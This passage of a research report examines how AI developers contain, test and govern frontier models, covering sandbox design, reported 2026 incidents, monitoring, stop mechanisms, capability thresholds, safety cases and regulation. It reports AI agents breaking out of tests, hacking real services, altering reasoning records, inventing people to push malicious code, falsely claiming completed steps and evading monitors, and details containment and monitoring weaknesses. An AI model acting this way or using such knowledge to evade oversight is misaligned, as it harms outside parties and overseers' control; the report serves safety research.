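1. Block every channel in or out that the developers didn't intend, including less obvious ones such as radio interference.
2. Protect the logs, so that researchers see what the system really did and not what it would like them to see.
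3. Provide reliable tripwires, which are automatic checks that stop the system and alert the developers when it goes somewhere it shouldn't.
4. Make tests reproducible, so that the same inputs produce the same behaviour.
5. Allow a secure reset that returns the hardware to a clean state after each test.
6. Keep separate tests from passing information to each other.

Unplugging the network cable helps with the first requirement but does little for the others. No software available in 2016 met all six requirements. Babcock and colleagues recommended several overlapping layers of protection, with alarms, because a capable system might find an unknown flaw in any one layer.

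Layers of containment help less than you would expect from multiplying their failure rates, because a model that is better at finding software flaws is better at getting through every layer. If three layers each have a 10% chance of failing, and the failures are unrelated, all three will fail one time in 1,000. If the model's skill raises each chance to 50%, all three will fail one time in eight.

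An AI could also get out by persuading the people running the test. Babcock and colleagues mention role-playing games in which Yudkowsky, playing an AI, persuaded people playing its guards to let it out, although they had money at stake. Other players later got the same result. These games were between humans, so they are weak evidence about any particular AI, but they show that financial incentives don't always stop guards from giving in. Babcock and colleagues concluded that above some level of intelligence, nobody should have an unrestricted conversation with an untrusted system, and that above a still higher level, people should be careful even with its logs.

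One strict solution is to let the system answer only a few multiple-choice questions. Ten questions with four options each allow about a million sets of answers, so the system's answers carry less information than five typed letters. The system couldn't make a persuasive speech, but it also couldn't show that it can write a working attack, so testers would learn very little. Babcock and colleagues call measures like this "heavy" containment. "Light" measures are about as burdensome as adopting a new piece of software, and "medium" ones noticeably slow the work or the system. They thought researchers at the time would accept only light ones.

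### Simulated worlds

A system that learns from experience learns little in an empty container. Jacob Cannell, who writes about brain-like AI on the forum LessWrong, proposed in 2022 that developers fill the container with a simulated world, which he called a "simbox". AI agents would develop there without knowing it was simulated, while researchers watched how they behaved. Cannell mainly wanted to test whether the agents cared about each other, but researchers could use the same set-up to measure how fast a new design learns.

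The simbox depends on controlling what the agents know. In a low-technology or fantasy world, they would never come across a computer, so they would have no concept of the software they were running on.

Byrnes has called for research on a secure sandbox that is also easy to use. He expects a brain-like AI to behave erratically early in its training, or even to plan against its developers, and he wants it to go through that stage without internet access. He gives the project three stars out of five, mostly because he doesn't know enough about the subject to champion it. Ease of use matters because a team in a hurry may skip a sandbox that takes weeks to set up.

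The main objection to the simbox is that testers can't learn whether a system could hack a computer if its world has no computers. They would have to add computers to find out, and each piece of realistic knowledge they add removes some of the ignorance that was supposed to contain the system.

Language models are also unsuitable, because they have already read about computers, AI companies and safety tests. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on an open-source agent it had sandboxed on its research platform. Despite some countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its operators was, and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research. A system that had never read human text couldn't do this, though it might still notice bugs in its world, as the Mario player would.

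Without human text, developers would also lose their easiest way to make a system capable. A simulated world therefore seems most useful for small prototypes of a design that learns from scratch anyway. Developers could compare how quickly the prototypes learn before training any of them on human text.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that they hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. The models were trying to get the answers to the test, much as Babcock and colleagues had predicted ten years earlier.

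*'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) notes that OpenAI's monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing. Sam Manning of GovAI, a think tank, told reporters that the agents had tried to cover their tracks and change the records of their reasoning. If so, the container failed to secure its logs as well as to confine the agents.

Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found no sign that the models had tried to hide what they did, but still judged the behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their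 tasks recklessly. According to Gioino, the models that hacked three companies were running without the monitoring and filters that Anthropic uses on public versions.

These models did harm partly because they treated the real world as a test, whereas testers usually worry that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use. Telling a model that nothing it does will matter may reveal more of its abilities, but it also removes a reason for the model to hold back if the test environment turns out not to be isolated.

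AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a UK case that involved no escape, because the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access. This was a routine hacking test, run with the developers' filters switched off to see what the agents could do under the conditions a real attacker would have. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Nine of the 10 were among the 43 runs that used Claude Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 that used GPT-5.6 Sol.

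In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on somebody being alert.

AISI attributes what happened partly to the instructions. In some runs, a mistake in them led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task by permitted means. The instructions also didn't tell the agents not to deceive people, because that hadn't seemed necessary with earlier models. But some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so better instructions would probably not have prevented all of it. AISI doesn't know when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

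One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used these. Internet access therefore made the tests less reliable as well as less safe. It let information pass between tests that were supposed to be separate, and an agent that succeeds with another agent's accounts hasn't shown what it can do alone.

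OpenAI paused its most advanced training work for 11 days after a model in training reached the internet on September 20. This was its second pause in three months. The first came after the attack on Hugging Face, when OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would halt reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. Its largest planned run stayed on hold after that.

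### Offline training and faster stops

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training*, reports that OpenAI's most advanced models can now search and browse a saved copy of the web during training. Anthropic cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations on October 9. OpenAI can't yet isolate its models completely, because running and monitoring tests still requires some outside connections.

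OpenAI tested the new environment by having teams of its strongest models attack it, using hundreds of billions of tokens. The models found flaws, including some in widely used open-source software, and OpenAI sent fixes to the affected projects. It says the models found no easy way to escape that its monitors would miss, but it expects future models to find flaws it doesn't know about. That expectation is reasonable, because each new model has to be contained by an environment that only weaker models have tested.

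Developers can also directly measure a model's ability to escape by putting a replica of the container inside a stronger one and asking the model to break out of the replica. In March 2026, AISI introduced a benchmark for breaking out of sandboxes. A high score would be a reason to strengthen the real container before running any other test.

The second change is live monitoring. OpenAI's system examines a model's internal activity at every token and passes anything suspicious to AI investigators, which review the whole sequence of actions. The company estimates that this adds about 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alarm was false, and are expected to pause the work if they can't.

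By November, OpenAI could stop a model much faster. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article, reports that research jobs now stop automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. When someone orders a halt, the model's output stops within 35 seconds.

If 1,000 agents each take one action every 10 seconds, they take 360,000 actions in an hour and 3,500 in 35 seconds. But the 35 seconds begin when somebody gives the order to stop, and in the UK incident most of the delay came before that. The agents' unsanctioned activity began on July 25, and AISI detected it on July 28 through its general security monitoring. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. A faster switch would have saved less than an hour out of about three days, whereas monitoring the test as it ran might have saved most of that time.

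AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026), by October 1 AISI had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, and could resume most of its work. Its testers now have to justify giving a system internet access, which used to be the default for these tests. They also check that the system can solve each task in the intended way.

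Other testers can use the Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), which covers tests with reduced safeguards. It recommends using passwords and keys that expire quickly and practicing emergency shutdowns. It also warns against relying on prompts or a model's own safeguards to contain the model, and Anthropic's four cases illustrate why.

Developers have moved from light to medium containment, in Babcock and colleagues' terms. Monitoring uses a noticeable share of their computing power, and the pauses delay their work by weeks. They accepted this overhead and delay only after their models had attacked real organisations.

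### Hacking tests with and without the internet

A hacking test without internet access can underestimate what a model can do. A human attacker looks up manuals, downloads tools and reads about newly discovered flaws. Without these resources, a model may fail a task it could easily do with them, and its developers may then give it internet access because it failed. AISI had good reasons for allowing access, and says such settings were common practice in tests of advanced models.

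A test with live access puts strangers at risk, and a more thorough test endangers more people because it needs more runs. In AISI's test, agents took unsanctioned actions in about 8% of runs. Suppose that better controls reduced this to one run in 1,000. Testers need about 30,000 attempts to rule out a success rate above 1 in 10,000. If they made all of them with live access, they would still expect about 30 runs in which an agent acted against somebody outside.

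Testers should therefore make nearly all their attempts offline and put as much as they can inside the container, including manuals, common tools and copies of the software under attack. They will still want to know how much more the system could do with live access.

Developers can estimate how much live internet access would help a new model by testing an older, weaker one with and without it. In a hypothetical example, the older model solves 20% of the tasks offline and 25% with live access. A new model that solves 40% offline might then solve about 45% with live access if the benefit is a fixed number of points, or about 50% if it grows in proportion. A more capable model might benefit much more than either figure suggests, for instance by finding people online to help it. The estimate would help developers choose a safety margin, but they shouldn't treat it as a measurement.

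If some live attempts are necessary, testers can limit them to a short list of approved sites and have a person check each action first. In 2023, Barnes's team had a person carry out GPT-4's browsing commands. This protected websites better than it protected people, since the TaskRabbit worker still got a false answer about who was asking for help. The person checking the actions has to be willing to refuse them. Checking by hand also becomes impractical when an agent takes thousands of steps, and an agent that works slowly under supervision may not show what it could do at full speed.

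### Recorded websites and simulated users

A saved copy of the web works well for anything the system only needs to read, such as documentation or descriptions of known flaws. Unlike the live web, it stays the same, so testers can repeat a test under the same conditions. They can also remove pages that contain the answers.

The weakness of a recorded copy of the web is that its pages don't respond. A system can't use them to open an account, rent a server or receive an email. It also can't read anything published after the copy was made, and if it looks for an ordinary page that nobody saved, it may infer that it is in a test. Testers can fill some of these gaps by running real software inside the container. For example, they could install a code-sharing site with projects and accounts, and let the system change anything on it.

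They can also replay real situations. After its long-running model misbehaved while staff were using it, OpenAI reconstructed some of those situations and ran the model in them again with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. But the model didn't always repeat its earlier behavior, partly because of chance and partly because the reconstructions were imperfect, so a replay without misbehavior is weak evidence that the problem is gone.

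Simulated users can replace real ones when testers want to know whether a system will attempt a particular action. AISI reported in September 2026 that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks plant harmful code in software that other people will install. AISI could compare the models without putting anyone outside the test at risk.

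It is much harder to learn from simulated users whether the attempt would work. In the UK incident, a human maintainer became suspicious and rejected the code. A language model playing that maintainer might accept the code at once or refuse everything, and testers would need results from real people to know which was more realistic. The system being tested might also recognise another AI's writing style and change its behaviour.

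Persuasion is the hardest ability to test without real people. Anthropic discounted a high manipulation score for Mythos 5.1 partly because the targets were simulated. Testers could use volunteers who know they are talking to an AI, keep the conversations short and have someone read each message before passing it on, but each precaution makes the conversations less like those a released system would have. Using volunteers also gives the system a little access to people before its developers have decided whether to allow it. The developers therefore have good reason to wait until they have results from the tests that need nobody outside the team.

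## Using the results to decide who and what gets access

Before testing starts, somebody has to decide what will follow from each possible result. Large AI companies usually do this with capability thresholds, which pair a description of an ability with the precautions a model needs once it has that ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main levels, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI won't deploy a model that reaches "High" until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches "Critical", the company also requires safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

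OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two reports that staff prepare for the decision. One assesses whether the model has crossed a threshold, and the other covers the safeguards and how well they work. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments, reviews both reports, judges the remaining risk and makes a recommendation. Company leadership can approve or reject it, and a board committee oversees the process. The leaders who make the final decision also run a business that loses money when a model is delayed.

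Developers can restrict some of a model's abilities instead of releasing or withholding the whole model. Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI offers some of its strongest abilities only to people it has vetted, through a cyber-defence programme called Daybreak and a life-sciences model called Rosalind.

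### How much margin to leave

If a company sets its alarm threshold exactly at the dangerous level, the alarm will go off only when the company already has a dangerous model. The safety margin has to allow for growth between tests, the time it takes to reach a decision, and abilities that the testers failed to bring out. Mowshowitz stressed the last of these in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on an early version of the policy. Internet users will eventually get more out of a model than any test team can.

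In 2023, companies planned their tests around "effective compute", which counts better training methods as if they were extra computation. Anthropic's first policy called for a test after every fourfold increase and a sixfold safety margin. OpenAI's first framework called for a test at every doubling.

Suppose a design becomes dangerous at 60 units of effective compute and the alarm is set to go off at 10, a sixfold margin. If the company tests each time effective compute quadruples, it could test just below 10 units without triggering the alarm, then not test again until just below 40. At that point, effective compute could grow only 1.5-fold before the model became dangerous. If the company tests at every doubling, the alarm goes off just below 20 units at the latest, which leaves room for a threefold increase.

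This works only if danger grows fairly steadily with computation. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* gives in-context learning as a counterexample. This ability of a language model to pick up a task from its prompt emerged fully over a fivefold increase in computation. Another ability might change the risk within a threefold increase, so tests at Anthropic's fourfold interval could miss the change until it was complete. The post therefore calls OpenAI's shorter interval better, provided the company can stick to it.

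With a new design, developers don't know how much extra computation an improved training method is worth, so they can't be sure how much effective computation separates two tests. They can pause training until they have the test results. This leaves expensive chips idle, but it prevents the model from exceeding the safety margin while people are still reading the report.

A small laboratory can't afford the full set of tests at every step. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a draft policy for developers whose models are not yet among the most advanced, starts with cheap preliminary tests and has both "pre-hazard" thresholds and thresholds for hazardous abilities. Starting with cheap tests is sensible for most small developers, but those working on a system that learns from experience should also test how fast it learns from the start.

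### The argument that a system is too weak

A low score is a reason to grant access only as part of an argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four arguments a developer could make: that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls are strong enough to prevent one, that the system could cause one but is trustworthy enough not to, and that trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe.

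The argument from inability is the most attractive for a weak system because it doesn't depend on the system's intentions or on anyone's ability to restrain it. Goemans and colleagues (2024) wrote a template for making this argument about hacking, *Safety case template for frontier AI*. It starts with ways in which a model could contribute to severe harm, turns them into practice tasks, and connects the test results to a claim about risk. Applied to a request for internet access, the argument goes roughly like this:

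1. The system's hacking could cause severe harm only in one of the ways on a list.
2. Each way requires the system to do something hard, such as finding an unknown flaw in well-defended software.
3. Any system that could do the hard thing could also do an easier practice task.
4. Testers tried to get the system's best performance, and it failed the practice tasks.
5. The system therefore can't do the hard things now.
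6. It will still be unable to do them for as long as it has internet access.
7. Giving it internet access therefore won't lead to severe harm through hacking.

Someone could dispute several of these steps, since the list of harms may be incomplete and the system may have failed on purpose. But even if the first five steps are true, step 6 fails when the system's abilities can grow. The test took place on one day, but the conclusion covers months of use. That gap may be small for a model with fixed weights and tools, but it is large for a system that keeps learning or that customers can train further. Granting internet access on the basis of this argument makes the gap larger and helps make one of the argument's steps false, because the system can then find the manuals and software it needs to learn hacking.

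Developers can repair the argument by narrowing step 6. They might claim that, until March 1, this version of the system will be unable to do the hard tasks with frozen weights, the listed tools and no more than 500 hours of saved notes. To support this, they could give a sealed copy the same tools and 1,000 hours of notes, ask a training team to improve it, and check that it still fails the tasks. Permission would end on March 1, or earlier if any of the conditions changed. For a new design, the weak point is the training team, which may fail to improve the system only because nobody yet knows how to train such a system well.

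OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" even for familiar designs. It doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

### What passing the test is worth

If 2% of 10,000 new systems are dangerous, and a test misses 30% of the dangerous systems and wrongly stops 10% of the others, then 8,880 systems pass and 60 of those are dangerous. A pass should therefore lower developers' estimate of the chance that a system is dangerous from 2% to about 0.7%.

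| | Pass | Stopped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Harmless | 8,820 | 980 | 9,800 |
| Total | 8,880 | 1,120 | 10,000 |

Of the 8,880 systems that pass, 60 are dangerous, so **a system that passes has about a 0.7% chance of being dangerous**, about a third of the chance before testing. If developers approve 100 such systems, and the systems are independent, there is about a 49% chance that at least one is dangerous.

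Whether 0.7% is low enough depends on what access the system would get, so the same test result could justify a small staff trial but not a public release. If a dangerous system could do at most $10 million of damage in the trial, the expected loss from approving the trial is about $68,000. If it could do $10 billion of damage after public release, the expected loss is about $68 million.

For a new design, nobody knows the test's miss rate, which is the share of dangerous systems it fails to identify. To measure it, developers would need a group of systems of that design that they already knew were dangerous, and they don't have one. They could hide abilities in copies of the system and see how many the testers find, but dangerous systems may not resemble the copies. They could use the rate measured for language models, but only by assuming that the new design shows its abilities in similar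 ways. Even if they had ten dangerous systems and the test identified all ten, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate would still be 26%.

The share of dangerous systems is unknown too, and errors in the two figures compound. The next table shows the chance that a passing system is dangerous, if the test still stops 10% of harmless systems.

| Share of systems that are dangerous | Test misses 10% | Test misses 30% | Test misses 80% |
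|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| 20% | 2.7% | 7.7% | 18.2% |

If the test misses 80% of dangerous systems, passing it is almost no evidence of safety. A developer who believes the risk is 0.7% could actually be facing 18%.

These figures also apply only on the day of the test. If 3% of the harmless systems that pass become dangerous over the next year, the share of dangerous systems among those with access will rise from 0.7% to about 3.7%. Even a perfect first test would have lowered that only to 3%. For a system that keeps learning, developers may gain more by retesting it or limiting its learning than by improving the first test.

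### Reviews before employees get a model

Employees often use a company's strongest model well before the public does. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its launch. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it. During such periods, a model may have access to source code, training systems and security controls that customers never see.

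Anthropic used to let staff start using a new version as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Mythos Preview seemed so capable during training that the company introduced a 24-hour review in February 2026. According to Anthropic, only a small group could use the model during the review, and it had no access to the internal tools where it would work as an agent.

Specialists in alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen quick assessments at once. They looked for sandbagging, measured how well the model could evade safeguards, and tried to get it to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys. They also gave it a week of real requests that staff had made to coding agents. In one version of the behavioural tests, they adjusted the model's internal activity to suppress its awareness of being tested.

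The reviewers found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and the model refused to steal the weights or keys. It was better than its predecessor at carrying out side-tasks without a monitor noticing, and it sometimes falsely claimed to have completed steps. Research leaders approved staff use, which began on February 24.

The review missed the most worrying behaviour, which Anthropic discovered only by monitoring the model while staff used it. The company says this happened because its automated tester could not easily simulate very long working sessions, a small group of users couldn't reproduce the variety of real work, and the 24-hour limit encouraged people to look for blatant failures. Some of the behaviour was also very rare. Monitoring later found attempts to get around restrictions in less than 0.01% of the model's outputs. At a rate of one in 10,000, reviewers who examined 1,000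 outputs would have less than a 10% chance of seeing any such attempt.

Anthropic plans to repeat the review for future models, with rehearsals and more tests inside the tools that staff use. A day is enough to catch a model that readily tries to steal its own weights, but reviewers would need longer to find out what an unfamiliar design can learn to do, because they would first have to work out how to use it.

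In November 2026, OpenAI described its reviews between stages, which cover the safeguards as well as the model. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust a model's alignment to prevent harm. 日本時事新聞 reports that before employees can use the model outside the isolated environment, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and how easily monitors can understand what it is doing. Some tests check for specific failures, such as getting around security restrictions. Others replay records of staff using Codex, the company's coding tool.

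OpenAI calls this move a major change in risk, because the model can then act directly on the company's own systems. Employees have the same filters against hacking and biological weapons as the public. Before public release, staff review the alerts from internal use, and outside organisations test the most capable models.

Google DeepMind organises its Frontier Safety Framework around "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. When a model reaches a relevant level, the company reviews a safety case before public launch. Version 3.0, from 2025, extends these reviews to large internal deployments of models that reach the levels for AI research. It also describes possible safeguards for high-stakes internal uses where there is "significant risk of the model undermining human control" (quoted in Delaney and colleagues).

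Different events trigger the three procedures. Anthropic introduced its review because one model looked unusually strong, OpenAI requires a review whenever a model moves between stages, and Google DeepMind's review depends on a model reaching a specified level of ability. OpenAI's rule suits a new design best, because the review starts even if nobody has noticed that the system is dangerous. Its tests would still need to change, since records of Codex sessions would be of little use for testing a system that doesn't write code yet.

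Companies also have to decide which employees get access. Delaney and colleagues warn that an employee could misuse or steal a model, and recommend that companies report how many people have each level of access and how they vet those people. Stix and colleagues propose basing levels of access on what each person needs, preparing a system card before staff use the model, and having a dedicated board oversee internal deployment. For a new design, limiting access to a few people also limits how much the system can learn from them before the next test.

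### Astra reaches the Critical level

OpenAI had to apply its highest threshold, Critical, in August 2026, while it was still developing Astra. After several days of tests and expert assessments, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached Critical in hacking. Without waiting for proof, it tightened its security controls, paused work on Astra that didn't meet them, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

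Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that the Astra delay may have been the first public case of a leading company slowing a model's development because of concerns about hacking. By August 18, OpenAI had moved some training and testing to more secure environments, but many jobs were still on hold. It restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on August 28.

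On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, but staff worried that it might have seen the answers, so they built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. The flaws were in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In other tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-defended browser to run commands on the computer, and went from an ordinary user account to full control of a well-defended operating system.

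After that, OpenAI could no longer argue that Astra was too weak to cause severe harm. The decision to release it depended on safeguards, which the company also had to test. In tests that tried to trick the models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also built tests that tempted a model to attack the systems around it instead of solving its task, as had happened in the Hugging Face incident. Without the usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra never did.

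Refusals alone would not stop a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past them, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries. OpenAI also uses filters, monitors accounts and limits who can use Astra for advanced hacking, so the real risk should be much lower. The second result is encouraging, but it would mean less if Astra recognised that the opportunities were fake.

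OpenAI was right to act before it was certain, but it acted late. On August 7, the company paused some of the work because it didn't meet the new controls, so people had already been using a possibly Critical model under weaker controls. A threshold set some way below Critical that triggered stricter controls on development would have given the company time to prepare.

*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that, for safety reasons, it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Such a decision can become expensive within weeks if a rival launches a model, so it is good evidence that the company's review can stop a release.

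### When the decision depends on judgement

In November 2026, Anthropic still based its safety argument for biology on what the model could not do. It judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for helping to create new weapons. Mowshowitz doubts that such testing would reveal a sudden jump in capability soon enough, and his doubt applies most where the assessment relies on comparison with earlier models.

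Comparing a new model with earlier ones works only while each model is slightly better than the last. Experts who work directly with the new model have a better chance of noticing a large improvement, but only after they have spent enough time with it. Developers can limit access until the experts have finished.

Anthropic has acknowledged that it relies increasingly on judgement. It says Mythos Preview was too capable for many of the tests with objective scores to be useful, so the company had to study noisy trends and ask staff about the model's strengths and weaknesses. It concluded that the model was below its threshold for automating AI research, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. Late in the process, it also found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities.

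Anthropic's policy changed in the same direction in February 2026. Earlier versions emphasised whether a particular test could show that a model had or hadn't crossed a threshold. Under the new version, the company still considers whether a model has crossed a threshold, but gives more weight to an overall assessment of risk. This makes sense when no single test can settle the question, but it also makes the decision harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic's most restrictive decision that spring was to keep Mythos Preview from general release. The policy didn't require this, and the company made the decision separately, largely because of the model's hacking ability.

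Outside testers can check a company's judgement if they get access early enough. METR had access to GPT-5 for three weeks before its public release, according to Delaney and colleagues. In its 2026 assessments of Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, METR relied partly on what Anthropic told it, because its own tests could no longer set a clear upper limit on the models' abilities.

Models that a company never plans to release may get no outside testing. The model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face was an internal research model of this kind, about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI control, published independent reports on it, but only after the attack.

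### What the law requires before staff use

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, whose texts are nearly identical, both cover developers' internal use of their own models. Delaney and colleagues explain that developers of frontier models must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks from this use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Developers must review whether their safeguards are adequate before they deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. They must also report on the risks of internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule.

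Companies have to follow the plans they publish, but neither law sets a minimum standard for those plans, so a company could comply with a weak one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, estimates the risks from weapons, hacking and loss of control, but says the company is still in the early stages of working out how to assess harmful manipulation.

The European Union's code of practice is more detailed, though it binds only the companies that sign it. It defines "use" of a model to include use by the company itself. Signatories must tell the EU's AI Office how they have used a model and how they expect to use it, including to develop or test other models. They must also protect against a model that tries to copy itself out of their systems or sabotage their work. The AI Act, on which the code is based, doesn't state explicitly whether its duties cover internal use.

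The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so it is too early to tell whether they will include testing a model before employees use it.

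*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments consider using safety cases to check whether companies comply with future rules. For a learning system, a regulator could require the safety case to include an expiry date and a limit on further learning, which would directly address the weakness in step 6.

**None of these rules reliably covers a new design tested at small scale.** The two state laws apply only to models trained with very large amounts of computation, and a prototype will usually use far less, even at a company the laws already cover. European officials can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, but they have to know about it first. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers write a risk report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, however they built it. That rule could cover an efficient new design,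 but only if its developers recognise it is riskier than the models they already have.

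## Why the problem has had less research than control

A rule about risky new designs works only if somebody can recognise such a design in time. Few researchers seem to work on this directly, whereas AI control is now an established field with its own papers and teams. Forecasting the danger of a new design has therefore plausibly had less research than control, though it is hard to find anyone who has shown this or even said it explicitly.

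### Who makes the claim

The AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios about AI, published its *Plan A* research list in July 2026. The list came out a day after "AI 2040: Plan A", a scenario in which the United States and China slow AI down and put off superintelligence until 2040. In the list, the group asks for more work on secret AI projects, treaty verification, regulation and economics. It doesn't describe forecasting as neglected, and it includes no item on predicting whether a new design could become dangerous.

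The closest item is a question about how AI software improves, and how much that progress would slow if governments limited experiments that need huge amounts of computing power. If small experiments are enough to find much better designs, dangerous ones could appear in places nobody is watching. The group guesses that cutting research computing tenfold would make runaway AI progress about six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8.

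Readers raised the same issue in comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the scenario. One feared that researchers would find a far more efficient learning algorithm, and that limits on data centres wouldn't stop it. Another thought that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large-scale computing. A third wanted the plan to treat any fall in the amount of computing AI needs as its main warning sign.

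Byrnes, who expects such an algorithm, lists eight research programmes for making brain-like AI safe. One is the secure sandbox he wants, but none is about using a prototype to predict how dangerous the full system would be. This omission makes sense because he already expects the design to become superintelligent and doesn't need a test to find out. Researchers who expect language models to become superintelligent first have little reason to build tests for other designs. Forecasts would be most useful to people who are unsure which designs will become dangerous, and neither of the other two groups has made them a priority.

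*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out priorities drawn up with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It describes capability tests as "almost ubiquitous" but very uneven in quality, and says that current tests can't rule out a given harmful ability. It also calls forecasting AI's effects on society "greatly under-emphasized". Because that work includes predicting progress in AI capabilities, the paper comes close to saying that the problem has had less research than control, but it doesn't make that claim.

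### Papers, staff and money

Nobody appears to have counted the papers, grants or staff devoted to this problem, so the claim that it has had less research than control rests on researchers' judgement. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* comes closest to a count. It sorts a year's work into research areas and estimates how many people work in many of them.

| Research area | Works listed | Estimated full-time staff |
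|---|---|---|
| AI control | 22 | 5–50 |
| Capability tests | 34 | More than 100 |
| Tests of working autonomously | 13 | 10–50 |
| Tests for sandbagging | 9 | 10–50 |
| Safety of brain-like AI | 6 | 1–5 |

The figures are rough because the reviewers spent about two hours on each area, used only public information and left out a lot of general capability testing. Even so, they are evidence against the claim if it covers all testing of what AI systems can do, because that field has more papers and probably more people than control.

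The evidence better supports the narrower claim that little research has gone into predicting what a new design could become. The review has no category for this work. That is weak evidence of neglect, since a relevant paper could be filed under another heading, but an area with dozens of full-time researchers would probably have had its own category.

Byrnes cites a tally through 2024 in which worldwide spending on the safety of highly capable AI was about $150 million a year, including company safety teams. He says almost all of it goes to language models and governance. He thinks technical alignment research unrelated to language models gets well under 1%, which would be less than $1.5 million a year.

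That is only indirect evidence, because most alignment research is about giving a system good aims, and a project to forecast language models' abilities wouldn't count towards the 1%. The total is also disputed. Byrnes notes that some people would count everything Anthropic spends, which he put at $5 billion a year and rising, while others would be outraged at the idea.

Much of the work on language models also helps with new designs. A team that has learned to unlock hidden abilities, or to forecast a large model's performance from small ones, has some of the skills needed to test them. AISI does general research on getting systems to show their true performance and on measuring it better. Casper and Mindermann point to studies that measure early signs that people could lose control of AI, such as a model's ability to copy itself, with particular tools and a particular budget. Testers of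 new designs would want to set up experiments the same way. But researchers doing this work usually start with a model they already know how to train and prompt.

### Few designs to practise on

Control researchers can test an idea on dozens of existing language models, but people who want to practise forecasting the danger of new designs have very few useful cases to practise on. Nearly all the worrying results so far have come from language models, so someone with no forecasting skill could have predicted "harmless" for every other AI design of the past 20 years and been right almost every time.

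This is an obstacle to forecasting danger, but a smaller one to forecasting ability. Researchers have invented many designs that improved by different amounts as they were made larger, and could practise forecasting how well such designs will perform at harmless skills such as translation or board games.

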